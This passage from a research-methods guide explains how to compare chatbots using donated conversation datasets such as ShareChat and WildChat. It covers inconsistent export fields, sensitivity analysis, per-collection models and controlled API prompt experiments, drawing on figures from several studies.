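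The alternative is to keep the richer fields and compare chatbots only where those fields exist. Amani and colleagues took this approach when they left unavailable fields empty. Researchers can then compare citations in Grok and Perplexity in detail, for example, while leaving out chatbots for which the dataset has no citation field. But each result covers a different group of chatbots. If Grok beats Perplexity on one measure and ChatGPT beats Grok on another, it doesn't follow that ChatGPT beats Perplexity on either.

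Richer fields can differ in meaning even when they have the same label. Biswas and Lin found that when an answer had recorded reasoning, users in ShareChat leaned towards disputing it rather than asking for evidence, while users in WildChat leaned towards asking for evidence. The researchers point to differences in formats, users and models. With Claude excluded, Grok is the only chatbot listed with thinking blocks in ShareChat, so "answers with reasoning" may largely mean Grok's answers in ShareChat and OpenAI models' answers in WildChat.

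Combining rich fields into a single indicator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Biswas and Lin counted an answer as having inspectable evidence if it contained a web address, a formatted link or a preserved source object. This combined indicator added only 483 answers to the 4,889 with a written address, which is surprisingly few given that more than 16,000 Grok and Perplexity conversations in the full dataset contain sources. The analysis excluded many answers in those conversations because no user message followed them, but the indicator may also have missed source objects.

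On balance, it is better to store the richer fields and choose the comparison separately for each measure. The researcher can then test a shared field on a chatbot that also has the richer one, which is impossible if the converter kept only the shared fields. If web addresses written in the answers identify only a tenth of the Perplexity answers that have source objects, they are a poor measure of sourcing, and the researcher should drop them for every chatbot. If they identify nearly all of those answers, the simpler measure may be good enough, at least for Perplexity.

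### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion changes. A team measuring sycophancy might include or exclude edited prompts, image replies and conversations whose active path it had to guess, which gives eight results. If ChatGPT's rate is higher than Claude's in all eight, the conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. If the order changes whenever image replies are included, readers need to know that the comparison depends on them.

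Every option has to be defensible. Comparing ChatGPT's first answers with Claude's final ones is a mistake, so it shouldn't count as one of the eight. The team should also choose the options before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to keep the ones that support its hypothesis.

Biswas and Lin's program found language that invoked research, experts or another authority in 31.9 per cent of answers, 24 times the share with a written web address. A human check of about 20 of these matches suggested that only 67 per cent were correct, which reduces the share to about 21 per cent and the ratio to 16. Assuming an accuracy between 43 and 85 per cent gives ratios from about 10 to 20. Authority language is still much more common than written addresses, but probably by a factor of less than 24.

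This calculation varies only the accuracy of the matches. It doesn't estimate how much authority language the program missed, and it can't restore sources that the dataset never saved. If many answers lost their links, the whole range from 10 to 20 is too high an estimate of what users saw. A narrow range can be wrong when every version is missing the same data.

Fitting a separate model to each collection is another useful check. In Biswas and Lin's combined model, the ratio of disputed to accepted answers was 1.80 times as high when an answer contained a web address. In separate models, it was 1.29 times as high for ShareChat and 1.39 times as high for WildChat. The association has the same direction in all three models, but the combined estimate is higher than either separate one. This can happen when a single model forces factors such as topic and answer length to have the same effect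 in both collections, so the separate figures are safer to quote.

### Controlled prompts

Sending the same prompts to each chatbot avoids many of these problems. The researcher can record every answer and tool call directly, and answers are regenerated only when the experiment requires it. However, the test may not resemble how people normally use chatbots.

To protect privacy, Amani and colleagues excluded conversations that contained personal information before their API experiment, then checked every remaining prompt by hand, because they were sending the prompts to other companies. A study of sycophancy that did the same would lose many of the conversations in which people describe their marriage, their health or their plan to quit their job. If it also used only the first message, as this experiment did, it would miss flattery that develops over a long conversation.

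Chatbots can also behave differently through the API than on their websites. In the donated chats, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several search queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time. Through the API, only GPT-5.3-chat sent several at once. An experiment using the API would therefore misrepresent how Grok and DeepSeek search on their websites.

Even with identical prompts, the researcher has to decide which answers to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 39.7 per cent of the pages it found across all its searches, but 31.8 per cent on the roughly 130 prompts for which all four models searched. The smaller set is fairer for comparing citation rates between models, but it doesn't represent Claude's searches in general because it excludes prompts for which any of the other models didn't search. DeepSeek has no citation rate in either set, so fields can be missing even in controlled experiments.

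In donated chats, Grok cited 1.8 per cent of the pages it found, while Grok-4.3 cited 25.5 per cent in a controlled test through the API. The difference is suspicious, but the test does not explain it. The questions, models and settings differed, and any of these could have contributed. Grok's export may also omit some citations.

Researchers can use a test account on the website to estimate how much an export omits. If they see 50 searches on screen and the parser finds 40, the export and parser together capture 80 per cent. A measured search rate of 8 per cent would then suggest a true rate of about 10 per cent. This correction assumes that donors' searches go missing as often as the test account's. The researchers would also have to repeat the test whenever the model or the export format changed.
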